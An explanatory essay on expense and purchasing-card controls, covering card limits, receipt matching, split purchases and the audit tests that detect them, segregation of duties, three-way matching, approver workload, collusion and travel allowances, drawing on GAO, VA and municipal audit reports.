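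Turning a policy into rules makes its vague parts visible. "Avoid expensive purchases" has to become a dollar limit, and a limit of $500 blocks a necessary purchase at $510 while allowing a pointless one at $490. The firm can send charges near the limit to a manager, but then it needs managers with time to review them.

**Receipt matching.** The employee photographs a receipt or forwards an email. The software extracts the merchant, date and total, and looks for a card charge that matches them. A $300 receipt and a $300 charge from the same shop on the same day are easy to pair.

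Many ordinary purchases are harder to match. A restaurant adds the tip later, or a shop sends an order in two parcels and charges for each. With a foreign purchase, the amount in the card's currency isn't final until capture. The software therefore has to tolerate some differences, and a wider tolerance makes the wrong receipt more likely to match.

Refunds also cause trouble. Stripe calls linking a refund to its original purchase "an inexact science" and says it may link the refund to the wrong purchase or to none. If an employee returns the monitor, the records might show a properly matched $300 purchase and a separate, unexplained $300 credit.

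A match shows only that a document agrees with a charge. The receipt could still be forged, or it could be genuine but for a personal purchase, such as a coat.

**Automatic locking.** If no receipt arrives within, say, seven days, the platform can make the card inactive. Every new charge then fails the first test in the pseudocode until the employee sends the receipt. In the earlier formula, *p* × *L* > *g*, the penalty *L* is small, but the chance of detection *p* is close to one. This is probably enough to make an employee look for a missing receipt, since the gain *g* from not bothering is also small. It won't do much to stop an employee who uploads receipts for things she shouldn't have bought.

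Locks can also stop legitimate work. A technician who forgot a $12 receipt for cable ties may be unable to buy the part that would restart a machine. A firm could lock only cards with several missing receipts, or let a manager lift the lock immediately.

**Model-based review.** Some platforms use language models to review expenses. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that Brex uses AI agents to automate expense workflows and reduce manual review. Software of this kind can compare a claim and its receipt with the written policy, then approve the claim, ask for more information or pass it to a person.

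This extends automatic checking to clauses that the issuer can't test. If the policy forbids alcohol, the model can look for wine on an itemised restaurant bill. It has much less evidence about the purpose of a purchase. An employee can type "client dinner" whether or not a client was there, and a well-written explanation may get a purchase approved when the facts don't justify it.

The firm also needs to check some of the claims the model approves. If people review only the claims it flags, they will find its unnecessary objections but not the bad claims it passed. A random sample of approved claims would reveal some of those, provided the reviewers look beyond the documents the model used.

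### One software subscription

Suppose a designer wants a drawing program that costs $40 a month. She files a request with the price and her reason, and chooses the team's software budget. Her manager checks that the firm has no spare licence and approves. The platform sets the money aside and creates a virtual card for that supplier, with a $45 monthly limit to leave room for tax and an expiry date a year away.

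The supplier offers a two-week free trial and checks that the card is valid by sending a request for $0. Stripe approves these requests by default if they pass basic security checks. Because no money moves, the amount limits can't block the request, even though the designer may have just agreed to a paid subscription.

After the trial the supplier requests $40. The card is active, the amount is below the limit and the merchant is the right one, so the issuer approves. The supplier collects the money the next day and emails an invoice. The designer forwards it, and the platform matches it to the charge.

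In the third month the designer forgets the invoice. The platform locks the card, the next renewal fails and the supplier suspends her account. She finds the invoice, the platform unlocks the card and the supplier retries the charge. The firm gets its record, but the designer loses perhaps an hour of work.

The limit can also block a routine charge merely because of its date. If the supplier bills every 30 days and the card's limit covers a calendar month, charges on 1 and 31 March fall in the same month. Together they come to $80, which exceeds the limit, so the issuer refuses the second. The administrator has to raise the limit or change the period it covers.

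In the sixth month the supplier raises its price to $48 and the charge fails again. This refusal is more useful, because the manager has to decide whether the program is worth the higher price. On an ordinary card with a $500 limit, the manager might not have noticed the increase.

Then the designer moves to a job where she doesn't need the program. The charges continue and pass every automatic check, because each comes from the right merchant, for the approved amount, with a genuine invoice. To find the waste, the firm needs data on who uses the program or a manager who asks whether anyone still wants it.

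Recurring payments may continue after a card expires. Stripe permits them on expired cards, so the firm has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder to stop them. Even then, it may owe the supplier money under the subscription contract.

Federal purchasing cards also renew automatically unless the administrator objects. The bank must send a list of expiring cards at least 90 days beforehand, and GSA gives administrators until 45 days before expiry to tell the bank which ones not to renew. A firm could use a similar list to ask managers which subscriptions they still need.

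### Whether the platforms reduce misuse

Tighter limits should reduce some losses, because a thief can spend less with a stolen card number that has $45 left on it than with one that has $20,000. GAO concluded from its audits that agencies could control their programmes better when they restricted cards and credit limits to what their operations required. This independent judgement is based on many cases, although GAO didn't measure how much misuse a lower limit prevented.

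The case for complete platforms relies more on their sellers' claims. Brex says its AI agents help customers control spending and reduce manual review, and that its automation eliminates manual expense and accounting tasks. Its announcement gives no figures for misuse before and after a firm adopted the product. Less manual review might increase misuse if the people who used to read expense claims noticed things the software misses.

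Vendors could easily total the charges their software blocked, but the figure would be hard to interpret. Suppose a platform declined $100,000 of charges at one firm in a year. Perhaps $60,000 were legitimate purchases that went through after an administrator raised a limit. Employees might have paid for another $25,000 themselves and claimed the money back. That leaves $15,000, some of which would be honest mistakes. The total also excludes bad purchases that the platform approved.

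A simple comparison of misuse before and after adoption can't isolate the effect of the new platform. A firm that buys one may also rewrite its policy, cancel old cards and hire somebody to watch spending, perhaps because it has just discovered a fraud. Misuse could fall for any of those reasons. Reported misuse could also rise because the firm has started looking for it.

A better test would randomly assign some teams to move to the platform early and others later. Auditors would examine a random sample of purchases from both groups without using the platform's flags, and would check what each purchase was for as well as whether it had a receipt. They would also need to include expense claims, since an employee whose card no longer works for a purchase may pay for it herself and ask for the money back.

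## Splitting purchases and other ways around a limit

Suppose an office needs $27,000 of desks and its cardholder can charge no more than $10,000 at a time. The bank will decline one charge of $27,000 but approve three of $9,000, because it checks each charge against the limit separately. The purchasing rules, however, apply to the whole order. The federal definition of a micro-purchase, quoted in a GSA bulletin first issued in 2007 and revised in September 2025, refers to the "aggregate amount" of what the office acquires. Three charges for one set of desks are therefore still a $27,000 purchase, and the office should have sought competing quotes.

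Paying this way is called a split purchase. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) defines it as a single purchase that a cardholder intentionally divides into two or more to get around the micro-purchase threshold. GAO also uses the term when a cardholder is avoiding her own single-transaction limit, which may be lower. Under either definition, whether a purchase is split depends on what the office needed and what the cardholder intended, and the bank has no data on either.

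A cardholder can get around a single-transaction limit *T* by splitting a purchase of value *V* into *V*/*T* charges, rounded up. The cycle limit or a cap on the number of charges can restrict this only if the administrator sets it low enough. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Irregular Use of Purchase Cards by the Engineering Service* (2017) examined a VA hospital in Dublin, Georgia, where engineering staff had a limit of $3,000 per charge and monthly limits of $50,000 to $250,000. Even the lowest monthly limit allowed 16 charges of $3,000.

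### The usual test for splits

According to the Congressional Research Service, auditors typically look for several purchases from one vendor on one day that together exceed the cardholder's single-transaction limit. A looser version allows a few days between charges:

```
group charges by cardholder and merchant
for each group, take the charges made within 3 days of one another
if their total > single-transaction limit -> flag
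```

The invented examples below apply this test with a $10,000 limit. Delta and Elm are furniture shops.

| Charges | What the office needed | Largest total the test finds | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames pays Delta $9,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | One $27,000 set of desks | $27,000 | Yes |
| Ames and Boyd each pay Delta $6,000 on Monday | One $12,000 set of desks | $6,000 | No |
| Cole pays Delta $6,000 and Elm $6,000 on Monday | One $12,000 set of desks | $6,000 | No |
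| Diaz pays Delta $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 a week later | One $12,000 set of desks | $6,000 | No |
| Evans pays a laboratory supplier $5,500 on Monday and $5,500 on Wednesday | Chemicals, then a part for a machine that broke on Tuesday | $11,000 | Yes |

The test catches Ames's split but misses Boyd's, Cole's and Diaz's. It also flags Evans, who did nothing wrong. An auditor can catch Boyd by ignoring who held the card, Cole by ignoring the merchant, or Diaz by allowing more days between charges, but each change also flags more innocent purchases. If the window is a month, for example, an office that spends $3,000 a week on toner exceeds $10,000 with its fourth order.

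The VA's 2024 risk assessment used one of these wider tests, grouping charges by date, cardholder and card, apparently without requiring the same merchant, and flagging totals above $10,000. In a year of data, it found 12,144 potential splits involving more than 47,000 charges worth over $188 million. The team didn't examine any of the potential splits individually, so the assessment doesn't show how many were actual splits.

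An earlier VA screen, covering 2019, found some 226,000 potential splits worth more than $560 million, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. These average about $2,500 each, but a split around a $10,000 limit must total more than $10,000, so the 226,000 are probably individual charges rather than groups of them. The article also describes a different matching rule. The two screens therefore can't show whether splitting fell, although the 2019 figures seem far worse.

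The Dublin review gives a better idea of how often flagged purchases are actually splits. The inspector general's team searched about 5,100 engineering purchases for same-day charges from one vendor that together exceeded $3,000, and found 440. It examined a random sample of 115 and confirmed that 23 were parts of splits. The team estimated that about 89 of the 440, or one in five, were parts of splits, with a 90% confidence interval of 61 to 120.

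That estimate covers only purchases split within a few hours. The team discarded charges by the same cardholder if they were four or more hours apart, and charges by different cardholders if they were two or more hours apart. The estimate would therefore leave out a cardholder who placed one order at nine in the morning and the other at two in the afternoon.

Finding a suspicious group of purchases also doesn't help if nobody investigates it. In a joint review of purchases from fiscal 2017, inspectors general at 20 agencies found splits in 6.6% of a sample chosen because it looked risky. The Congressional Research Service notes that approving officials hadn't reviewed 38% of those splits. Officials had presumably reviewed and approved most of the others. The Social Security Administration, which found splits in 6.5% of its own sample, suggested that its staff lacked the time to investigate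 them.

### Deciding what counts as one purchase

Some split purchases are hard to dispute. In March 2014 a Dublin cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then 16 more from the same vendor 22 minutes later for about the same price. The limit was $3,000. The following January a colleague rented three copiers from one vendor in three orders within four minutes, for about $5,600 in total. The VA Office of Inspector General found no fraud at the hospital, but it hadn't examined whether the hospital needed what it bought. The purchases were still improper by GAO's definition because they avoided the rules on competition.

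Auditors can't judge a purchase without adequate records. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of VHA's Engineering Service Purchase Card Practices* found that 35 of 139 sampled purchases at a hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, were splits. For 33 purchases, the documentation was insufficient for the auditors to tell whether the payment was appropriate.

Even with good records, it can be hard to tell whether two purchases meet one need or two. When an office paints one room in March and another in June, the jobs count as one need if it already knew in March that both rooms needed painting, and as two if it found out about the second room later.

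Anchorage, Alaska, has tried to settle such questions in its card guide. The guide treats similar items as one purchase, so tables, chairs, desks and file cabinets all count as furniture. It also bars cardholders from avoiding a limit by spreading a purchase over different days, vendors or cards, which covers the three evasions in the table.

The Municipality of Anchorage Office of Internal Audit's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) identified at least 18 purchases, worth $129,327.79, that employees had split into 51 charges. One cardholder with a $2,500 limit paid a $4,165 invoice in two equal parts. In another department, four employees bought drones and accessories for $37,813.51 in 13 charges over eleven days in December, and several of the charges were just below the cardholders' limits. Cardholders told the auditors they had thought they could buy identical items on different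 days or for different purposes.

The auditors chose which purchases to examine by judgement, so the 18 cases are a minimum and can't be used to estimate the rate of splitting among the city's 40,834 card transactions that year. In response, management promised to monitor suspected splits above $5,000. That cut-off would exclude the $4,165 invoice and another of the auditors' examples, a $3,225 art preservation project that a cardholder paid for in two halves.

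Identical orders can also go from proper to improper when a contract expires. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards at Veterans Integrated Service Network* (2017) found nothing wrong with a regional hospital network's orders for restroom supplies while a contract covered them. After the contract expired, cardholders kept buying from the same supplier and made 18 split purchases worth about $73,000.

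Regular services raise a similar problem over a longer period. VA policy at the time required a contract for services that a hospital expected to cost more than $5,000 in a year. In fiscal 2014, one Dublin cardholder instead made 19 payments of $2,500 to a firm that cleaned floors and moved furniture. Another made nine payments, totaling about $24,000, to an equipment maintenance firm in ten months. The official who approved the nine knew the rule and checked that each purchase was within the limit and met a real need, but she didn't look at the yearly total. The inspector general classed these payments as missing contracts rather than splits, and a test that only compares purchases made within a few days of each other would have missed them.

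### Convenience checks and token quotes

A convenience check is a paper check drawn on the card account, used to pay sellers who don't accept cards. The seller doesn't send a card authorisation request, so a block on merchant category codes can't stop the payment.

At the end of fiscal 2006, a cardholder at the Department of Agriculture used these checks to buy a Toyota Land Cruiser for an overseas office. Each check had a $25,000 limit printed on it, so he wrote two for $25,000 and a third for $7,811. The fees on the three checks came to more than $1,000. He used a fourth check to buy a Toyota Sienna for another office.

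The cardholder wasn't stealing. GAO found records showing that the department had shipped the vehicles to the offices that asked for them, though it didn't check whether they needed them. One office had a "large chunk of money" to use before the year ended. Department policy required a GSA waiver before anyone bought a vehicle directly. The cardholder told his supervisor that he had broken the policy on purpose because he found the procedure too cumbersome, but managers took no action.

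Some check limits exist only as policy. The Department of Energy generally capped convenience checks at $3,000, yet one cardholder used them to pay more than $110,000 for two employees' relocation. Checks can also go to people who would not qualify as merchants. A Forest Service purchasing agent wrote about 180 checks to her live-in boyfriend over six years and embezzled more than $642,000. The checks averaged under $3,600, so only a very low cap per check would have hindered her much.

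Federal law now caps a convenience check at half the micro-purchase threshold, or $7,500. Buying the Land Cruiser under that cap would take eight checks. GAO also wanted agencies to use checks only when the vendor refuses cards, no other vendor is reasonably available, and ordinary procurement isn't practical. It wanted agencies to withdraw checks from anyone who misuses them.

A buyer can also leave a purchase above the threshold whole and fake the competing quotes. At the Department of Homeland Security, an employee asked a cardholder to buy three computers, for just over $8,000, from the employee's preferred vendor. The cardholder should have obtained competing quotes but instead asked the employee to supply two "higher priced" ones. A reviewer would have seen one purchase with the right number of quotes on file, and a test for split purchases would not have flagged it.

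### Making the split legal

The federal threshold is now six times what it was in 1994, while consumer prices have little more than doubled. Raising the threshold changes which purchases a cardholder has reason to split. For two of the purchases above, the table shows the fewest charges needed to stay within each threshold.

| Threshold for supplies | Since | Dublin's $5,800 of cables | $27,000 of desks |
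|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 1994 | 3 charges | 11 charges |
| $3,000 | 2006 | 2 | 9 |
| $3,500 | 2015 | 2 | 8 |
| $10,000 | 2017 | 1 | 3 |
| $15,000 | October 2025 | 1 | 2 |

Under the present threshold, a cardholder with a matching card limit could buy all 32 cables in one charge without getting a quote from another supplier. The Dublin split would disappear from the audit figures, but the hospital would be no more likely to compare suppliers than it was in 2014. A fall in splits after a threshold rises is therefore poor evidence that cardholders are behaving better.

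Legalising these purchases saves honest offices some paperwork, but even a slightly higher price on a $12,000 purchase cancels the saving. GSA reminds agencies that they don't have to set card limits as high as the threshold allows. Lower thresholds still apply to some services and construction.

Georgia's state government has kept its limits much lower. Its revised policy took effect on 1 February 2026 (Steele, 2026, *Announcement of Revised Statewide Purchasing Card Policy*). A single charge must be under $5,000, and a card's cycle limit normally can't exceed $24,999.99. State law requires competitive bidding for open-market purchases of $25,000 or more.

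Five charges of $4,999.99 come to $24,999.95, so under these limits a cardholder can't reach the bidding threshold on one card in one cycle, however she divides the purchase. She would need a second card or a higher limit, or she would have to wait for the next cycle. Agencies can raise limits temporarily, but they need written permission from the state purchasing division to exceed the standard ceilings.

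Georgia also requires documented approval before most purchases, though its new policy requires one approver instead of two. This gives the approver a chance to see the whole need before it is split into several charges. Urgent, unplanned purchases under $1,000 are exempt, which creates another limit that cardholders can avoid by splitting. A cardholder could avoid seeking approval for an $1,800 repair by reporting it as two urgent $900 repairs.

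### Purchases that cluster just below a limit

Economists look for evasion in the distribution of purchase values, without matching individual charges. If a rule begins at $10,000 and buyers avoid it, unusually many purchases should fall just below that value and unusually few just above it, a pattern called bunching.

To measure the excess of purchases just below a threshold, a researcher sorts purchases into narrow bands of value and counts the purchases in each band. She fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold and uses it to predict the counts nearby. The excess is the actual count just below the threshold minus the predicted count. Suppose the threshold is $10,000 and the curve predicts 100 purchases between $9,500 and $10,000, but the records contain 160. The excess is 60. If the curve also predicts 95 purchases in the next band up and there are only 50, then 45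 are missing.

The number of purchases removed from above the limit needn't equal the number added below it. Trimming a $10,200 order to $9,900 moves one purchase from above the limit to below it, while splitting a $19,600 order into two of $9,800 removes one from above and adds two below.

The best-known study of this kind concerns Czech public contracts, which are much larger than most card purchases. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, examined a reform that let officials choose which firms could bid on contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts became concentrated just below the new thresholds. Suppliers' usual prices are unlikely to explain the change because the thresholds were new, whereas studies of a single period have difficulty ruling out that explanation. Firms with anonymous owners also won contracts just below the thresholds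 more often, which suggests that some officials used their discretion to favour particular firms.

Bunching alone doesn't prove waste. A buyer may drop an optional extra to get under the limit, which saves the organisation money. A supplier who knows the limit may cut a price from $10,200 to $9,990 to spare the customer the paperwork, while another who knows it may raise a price from $9,000 to $9,990. All of these purchases land in the same band. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what the goods would have cost otherwise, or at least who won the business.

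An extreme American example has the same limitation. The Fiscal Times' *Here's One Shocking Way the VA Wastes $6 Billion a Year* (2015) describes a VA hospital in the Bronx whose staff used purchasing cards at least 2,000 times to buy artificial arms and legs at $24,999 each, one dollar under the limit. It is hard to believe that so many different limbs happened to cost the same, but the repeated price doesn't show what they were worth. The hospital could have overpaid for some and underpaid for others.

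Checking for bunching also misses many ordinary splits. The two cable orders at $2,900 would have added to a cluster below $3,000, but the copier rentals, at about $2,500, $1,500 and $1,600, would have added little or nothing. Neither half of Anchorage's art project came within $800 of the cardholder's limit.

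## Separate duties, approval and three-way matching

A cardholder who stays under every limit can still buy something the office doesn't need, or take the goods home. To guard against this, organisations use segregation of duties, which means that different people request, approve, receive and pay for each purchase. A dishonest employee then needs somebody else's help to complete a fraud.

The current rules for US federal agencies are in GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, which replaced the 2014 edition from fiscal 2026. GAO tells managers to have different people authorise a transaction, record it, review it and handle the goods. Many firms follow *Internal Control* (2013), a framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations, and GAO tries to keep the Green Book consistent with it.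 Where separating duties isn't practical, COSO asks management to develop alternative controls, and GAO does the same for offices with too few staff.

### What each separation prevents

Suppose a firm with 40 office workers orders 100 keyboards at $20 each. If the employee who requests the keyboards can also approve the request, she can order 60 more than the office needs and sell them. A separate approver can ask why 40 people need 100 keyboards, if he knows roughly how many people work there.

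A buyer who also receives the goods can send the keyboards to his own address and record that they reached the office. GAO told the Senate in 2004 that three Navy cardholders had exploited the lack of an independent receiver to buy $500,000 of goods for themselves. A separate receiver at the firm would have no keyboards to sign for, so the finance office would have a reason to withhold payment.

An employee who both receives goods and pays bills can invent a supplier, record a delivery that never happened and send the money to his own account. When somebody else controls the payments, his false delivery record isn't enough to get the money out.

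The people who run a card programme should also be separate from the people who spend through it. The Forest Service purchasing agent who embezzled money with convenience checks was also a card programme coordinator, according to GAO. Coordinators normally help monitor cardholders.

### Matching an order, a delivery and an invoice

The three-way match compares the records of these separate people. The buyer supplies the purchase order, the receiver the delivery record, and the seller the invoice. Suppose only 95 of the keyboards arrive, but the seller bills for all 100 at $21 each.

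| | Purchase order | Delivery record | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Unit price | $20 | – | $21 |
| Total | $2,000 | – | $2,100 |

The firm owes the agreed price for what arrived:

95 × $20 = $1,900.

The invoice is therefore $200 too high. The extra $1 on each of the 100 units billed accounts for $100, and the five missing keyboards, at $20 each, account for the other $100.

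Firms often accept small differences so that a few cents of rounding don't hold up a payment. With a 2% tolerance, the software would accept a unit price of up to $20.40 and a bill for up to 96 keyboards when 95 had arrived. This invoice fails both tests, since the price is 5% too high and the billed quantity exceeds the delivery by 5.3%. The finance clerk can pay $1,900 and ask for a corrected invoice. If the missing keyboards arrive later, the firm will owe another $100.

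A tolerance also gives the seller room to overcharge. A seller who knows about it could bill for 95 keyboards at $20.40 and collect $1,938, or $38 too much, without triggering a query. The same 2% overcharge on $1 million of purchases would cost the firm $20,000. A dollar cap on the tolerance, or a running total of each seller's small overcharges, would limit the loss.

The software also has to compare prices and quantities separately. If the seller billed for 100 keyboards at $19, the total would be $1,900, the same amount the firm expected to pay for 95 at $20. But at $19 each, the 95 keyboards cost $1,805, so the firm would overpay by $95 if the software compared only totals.

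A match also doesn't help much if the buyer can change the order after the invoice arrives. If the order price was $20 and the invoice price is $21, the buyer could raise the order price to $21 and the two would match. A seller might also send the same invoice twice, and the second copy would also match unless the system recorded that the firm had already paid. GAO lists unique invoice and order numbers among the ways to prevent such duplicates.

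The three documents can match perfectly even when the purchase is a bad one. If the office needed only 40 keyboards, all three would still show 100. If the buyer had accepted a price of $30 from a friend when other shops charged $20, they would all show $30, and the firm would overpay by $950 on 95 keyboards, nearly five times the error that the match caught in the example. To catch either problem, somebody who knows what the office needs or what keyboards cost must check the order before the firm places it.

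Services are harder to match than goods. Receiving staff can't count a consultant's work as they would a shipment, so the delivery record is often a note from the manager who hired her. The manager is then both requester and receiver, and if he records 100 hours, a bill for 100 hours will match even if she worked only 60.

### When one cardholder does several jobs

With a card, the same employee may decide what the office needs, choose the seller, place the order, collect the goods and check the statement. If the firm had bought the keyboards by card, the seller could have collected $2,100 before anyone counted the boxes. The cardholder would then have had to notice the error and ask for $200 back.

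Organisations replace the lost separation of duties with preapproval, a second person's signature for the goods (independent receipt) and the monthly statement review. All three can be fairly weak. When GAO tested card purchases from 2005 and 2006, it accepted an email or a blanket authorisation for routine purchases as evidence of approval. For receipt, it accepted anyone else's signature or initials on an invoice, packing slip or shipping document. Even by these standards, it estimated that about two in five purchases lacked proper approval, independent receipt or both.

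A signature shows that a colleague was willing to confirm that the goods arrived, but the organisation also needs property records to keep them from going missing later. In one of GAO's cases, a Navy cardholder spent $2,200 on 19 items, including five iPods and two monitors. The Navy couldn't document proper approval or show that the requester had received the items, and after extensive searches it found only a $150 printer. Everyone involved had since transferred. The command hadn't required staff to track items that are easy to steal, but it did so afterwards.

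If the preapproval and the independent signature are both missing, the statement review loses most of its independence. The documents in a three-way match come from three different people, but here the approving official may have only the cardholder's charge and a receipt the cardholder supplied. These will agree even if the cardholder bought the item for herself.

In the Green Book, GAO tells managers to strengthen detective controls and carry them out sooner when they can't use a preventive control that would suit the risk better. Since a card removes the check before payment, reviewing the online transactions weekly would fit that advice better than reviewing them monthly, at least for large or easily stolen items.

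Small organisations have fewer people to divide the work among. In fiscal 2002 the US Tax Court had a single purchasing cardholder, who spent $102,000, according to GAO's audit guide. An office like that can't give every step to a different specialist, but someone other than the cardholder can still open the bank statement and sign for deliveries.

### Why approving officials miss bad purchases

In 2001 GAO examined a Navy research and engineering centre in San Diego that had given cards to 36% of its employees. It found that one approving official certified the bills for all 1,526 cardholders, which covered an average of more than 700 individual statements a month. The official could have spent less than 14 minutes on each statement if they had done nothing else for 160 hours a month, or about 41 seconds if they had spent one eight-hour day a month on the job.

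The Navy's public works centre in the same city had six approving officials for 254 cardholders, or about 42 each. GAO considered its problem less serious. GAO found that managers at the research centre had ignored an internal review that identified some of the failings, mainly because cardholders and their supervisors had complained about the extra administration.

Other parts of the military had similar trouble. The Air Force had about one card for every seven employees, and GAO listed the number of cardholders per approving official as one of the main causes of weak control there. In a 2002 audit, GAO found that the Army lacked the guidance and staff to oversee its programme properly. GAO also reported that an audit of the wider Navy that year concluded that approving officials had too little time and training.

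The Defense Department later set a maximum of seven cardholders for each approving official. To comply, the San Diego research centre would have needed either 218 approving officials for its 1,526 cardholders or far fewer cardholders. A better ratio doesn't guarantee careful review, however. By March 2002 both San Diego units had cut the number of cardholders and added approving officials, but GAO still found serious weaknesses.

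Part of the reason may be that reviewing was nobody's main job, so officials had little to gain from an awkward conversation about a colleague's receipt. GAO testified in 2004 that approving officials' work fell under "other duties as assigned" and that their review was often a "rubber stamp". At one office of the Federal Aviation Administration, GAO found no evidence of any card training in five years for 67% of approving officials.

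Software can approve routine purchases and send the rest to a person. The 2025 Green Book includes automated approvals, with manual review of anything the system flags, among its examples of preventive controls. Automating approvals should leave reviewers more time for each difficult purchase, but it won't help with a bad purchase that looks routine.

A US postmaster used his purchasing card to subscribe to two internet dating services. The subscriptions were the only charges on his statements, so excessive workload doesn't explain why the Postal Service authorised and paid every one. GAO says they lasted 15 consecutive months, although the dates it gives, April 2004 to October 2006, span 31. The charges came to more than $1,100, which he eventually repaid.

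The approving official had very little to read, and there were no legitimate purchases to hide the dating-service subscriptions. The seller's line of business was enough to make the charges suspect, so a better receipt would have added almost nothing. Either nobody looked at the statements or somebody looked and didn't object. Blocking the merchant category code for dating services would probably have done more good than the approving official did, without taking more staff time.

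A reviewer also needs enough independence to refuse a charge. An assistant who reviews her boss's card may approve a doubtful dinner because the boss controls her pay and promotion. The firm can avoid this by sending the statement to the finance office or to someone above the boss.

The same pressure can affect the buyer. A NASA cardholder bought two iPods for about $800 at his supervisor's request. NASA officials said the devices were for storing official data, but GAO found the supervisor's name engraved on both and his personal photos, songs and videos on them. If the supervisor was also the approving official, he would have been deciding whether a purchase he had requested was proper.

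A correct objection can be worth much less if it comes late. From July 2005, a subcontractor made 91 charges totalling $115,000 to a Forest Service card for fitting tyres. Neither the cardholder nor the approving official noticed the improper charges until March 2006. The bank required cardholders to dispute unauthorised charges within 60 days, so the cardholder recovered only $39,000. Catching the problem in the first month would have left time to dispute nearly all the charges and would probably have prevented the later ones.

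Even a conscientious reviewer may have too little information about the items bought. One Navy purchase of "general office supplies" came to just over $900, including $400 for a Sony camera and $200 for an iPod. The cardholder, the requester and the approving official all said they couldn't remember anyone asking for or receiving the iPod. If the approving official saw only the merchant's name and the total, the purchase would have looked like a large order of office supplies.

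GAO estimated that $4.8 million of $10.6 million in purchases at the Department of Housing and Urban Development lacked enough documentation for an approving official to judge them. An Interior Department audit, summarised in GSA's *The U.S. Department of the Interior (DOI) Needs to Improve Internal Controls*, called for supporting documents that identify what the cardholder bought, for whom and why. It also recommended holding people accountable for failing to do their reviews. Accountability seems at least as important as documentation, since the postmaster's approving official already had enough information to object.

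### When the separate people cooperate

Separating duties works because a fraud that needs two people is less likely than one that needs only one. Suppose one employee in 50 would steal from the firm given the chance. If a manager picked the buyer and the receiver at random, and neither influenced the other, both would be dishonest in about one pair in 2,500.

That figure is too optimistic, because people don't choose their accomplices at random. A dishonest buyer can spend years learning which colleague is short of money or never asks questions. She might also be the receiver's friend or manager. The Green Book says that separating duties can't provide absolute protection, because employees may collude.

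In the order for 100 keyboards, the buyer could arrange for the seller to deliver only 60 and the receiver to sign for 100. The seller then bills for 100 at $20 each, the three documents agree, and the finance office pays $2,000, which leaves the conspirators $800 to share. Matching doesn't detect the fraud because it only compares the documents, and the receiver and the seller have both falsified theirs.

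Collusion changes both *p* and *g* in the earlier deterrence formula, *p* × *L* > *g*. Each conspirator's gain *g* is smaller because they split the money, but the chance of detection *p* may also fall sharply because the person whose job was to catch the fraud is now part of it. Detection then depends on someone outside the arrangement, or on one conspirator reporting the other. Conspirators who control several steps can also steal more at a time, and surveys of fraud examiners find larger typical losses when more people take part.

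An employee can also collude with an outsider. A buyer who takes a kickback for agreeing to a $30 price doesn't need help from the receiver, who will truthfully record that the keyboards arrived. The Forest Service agent's partner was also outside the agency, which didn't detect her checks to him until a whistleblower contacted the department's inspector general.

Colleagues may also undermine the separation of duties without intending to steal. The Homeland Security cardholder who let a requester supply the "higher priced" quotes for his preferred computers may have thought she was being helpful. The requester and the buyer were still separate people, but the requester had effectively chosen both the seller and the competing quotes.

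Job rotation and mandatory leave bring in someone who is not part of the collusion. With rotation, the firm periodically assigns a different reviewer or receiver. If one in ten possible reviewers would go along with a fraud, a randomly chosen replacement has only a 10% chance of being a willing partner. The conspirators may stop before the change, which at least limits the loss.

Rotating reviewers can lose knowledge of what a department normally needs. A reviewer who has worked with a laboratory for five years may know that a $900 pump should last a decade, while her replacement may approve a new one every spring. A firm could keep the experienced reviewer and have a second person check a sample of her approvals, though this takes more staff time.

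Mandatory leave is most useful against frauds that need regular attention. A receiver who signs for missing keyboards every week can't easily do so during two weeks' leave. His substitute may count 60 keyboards and ask where the rest are. The firm has to give the substitute the real work, suspend the absent employee's access and make sure the jobs don't wait for his return.

An approving official who reviews card statements on the last day of each month can take the first two weeks off without anyone else seeing a statement. The leave should cover a review date, or the substitute should recheck the previous month's approvals.

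## Travel allowances, caps and the test of reasonableness

A three-way match works only if the firm and the seller agreed a price beforehand. An employee on a business trip can't give the finance office a purchase order for next Tuesday's dinner, because she doesn't yet know where she will eat. Firms usually control such costs by paying a fixed daily allowance (a per diem), reimbursing what the employee spent up to a cap, or reimbursing whatever is reasonable.

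### What a traveller gains by spending less

The three methods give a traveller different reasons to economise. Here the firm has set $80 a day for food.

| She spends | Fixed allowance of $80 | Reimbursement up to $80 | Reimbursement of reasonable costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Firm pays $80; she keeps $30 | Firm pays $50 | Firm pays $50 |
| $80 | Firm pays $80 | Firm pays $80 | Firm pays $80 if a reviewer accepts it |
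| $100 | Firm pays $80; she pays $20 | Firm pays $80; she pays $20 | Firm pays $100 if a reviewer accepts it |

Say she could eat adequately for $50, and better food for $80 is worth an extra $10 to her. With the allowance, the better food would cost her $30 of her own money, so she goes without it. With the cap, it costs her nothing, so she orders it, and the firm spends $30 on something she values at $10. Above $80, the allowance and the cap work the same way because she pays the excess herself.

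The firm pays $80 however little she eats, so it benefits from her thrift only if it lowers the rate. If travellers with a cap spend $75 on average but could manage on $50, an allowance of $60 would save the firm $15 a day and leave them $10 to keep.

An allowance can also encourage employees to save money in ways that hurt their work. Buying a cheap sandwich does no harm, but an engineer who keeps $60 of the allowance by sleeping in a noisy motel an hour from the site may work badly the next day. A cap on hotel costs removes that temptation because the firm reimburses only what the engineer spends.

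When a firm reimburses "reasonable" costs, employees' incentives depend on the reviewer. If everyone learns that he never questions a food bill under $90, the firm effectively has an unwritten $90 cap.

### How GSA sets the federal rates

The US government uses an allowance for meals and a cap for hotels, though it calls both "per diem". GSA sets the rates for the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. According to GSA's *Maximum Per Diem Reimbursement Rates for the Continental United States (CONUS)* (2026), the standard lodging cap rose by $3 to $113 a night on 1 October 2026, after a year's freeze. The standard allowance for meals and incidentals, such as tips to porters, stayed at $68, for a total of $181 a day. The lodging cap is higher in 295 more expensive areas, and GSA's *FY 2027 per diem highlights* gives a range of $68 to $92 for meals.

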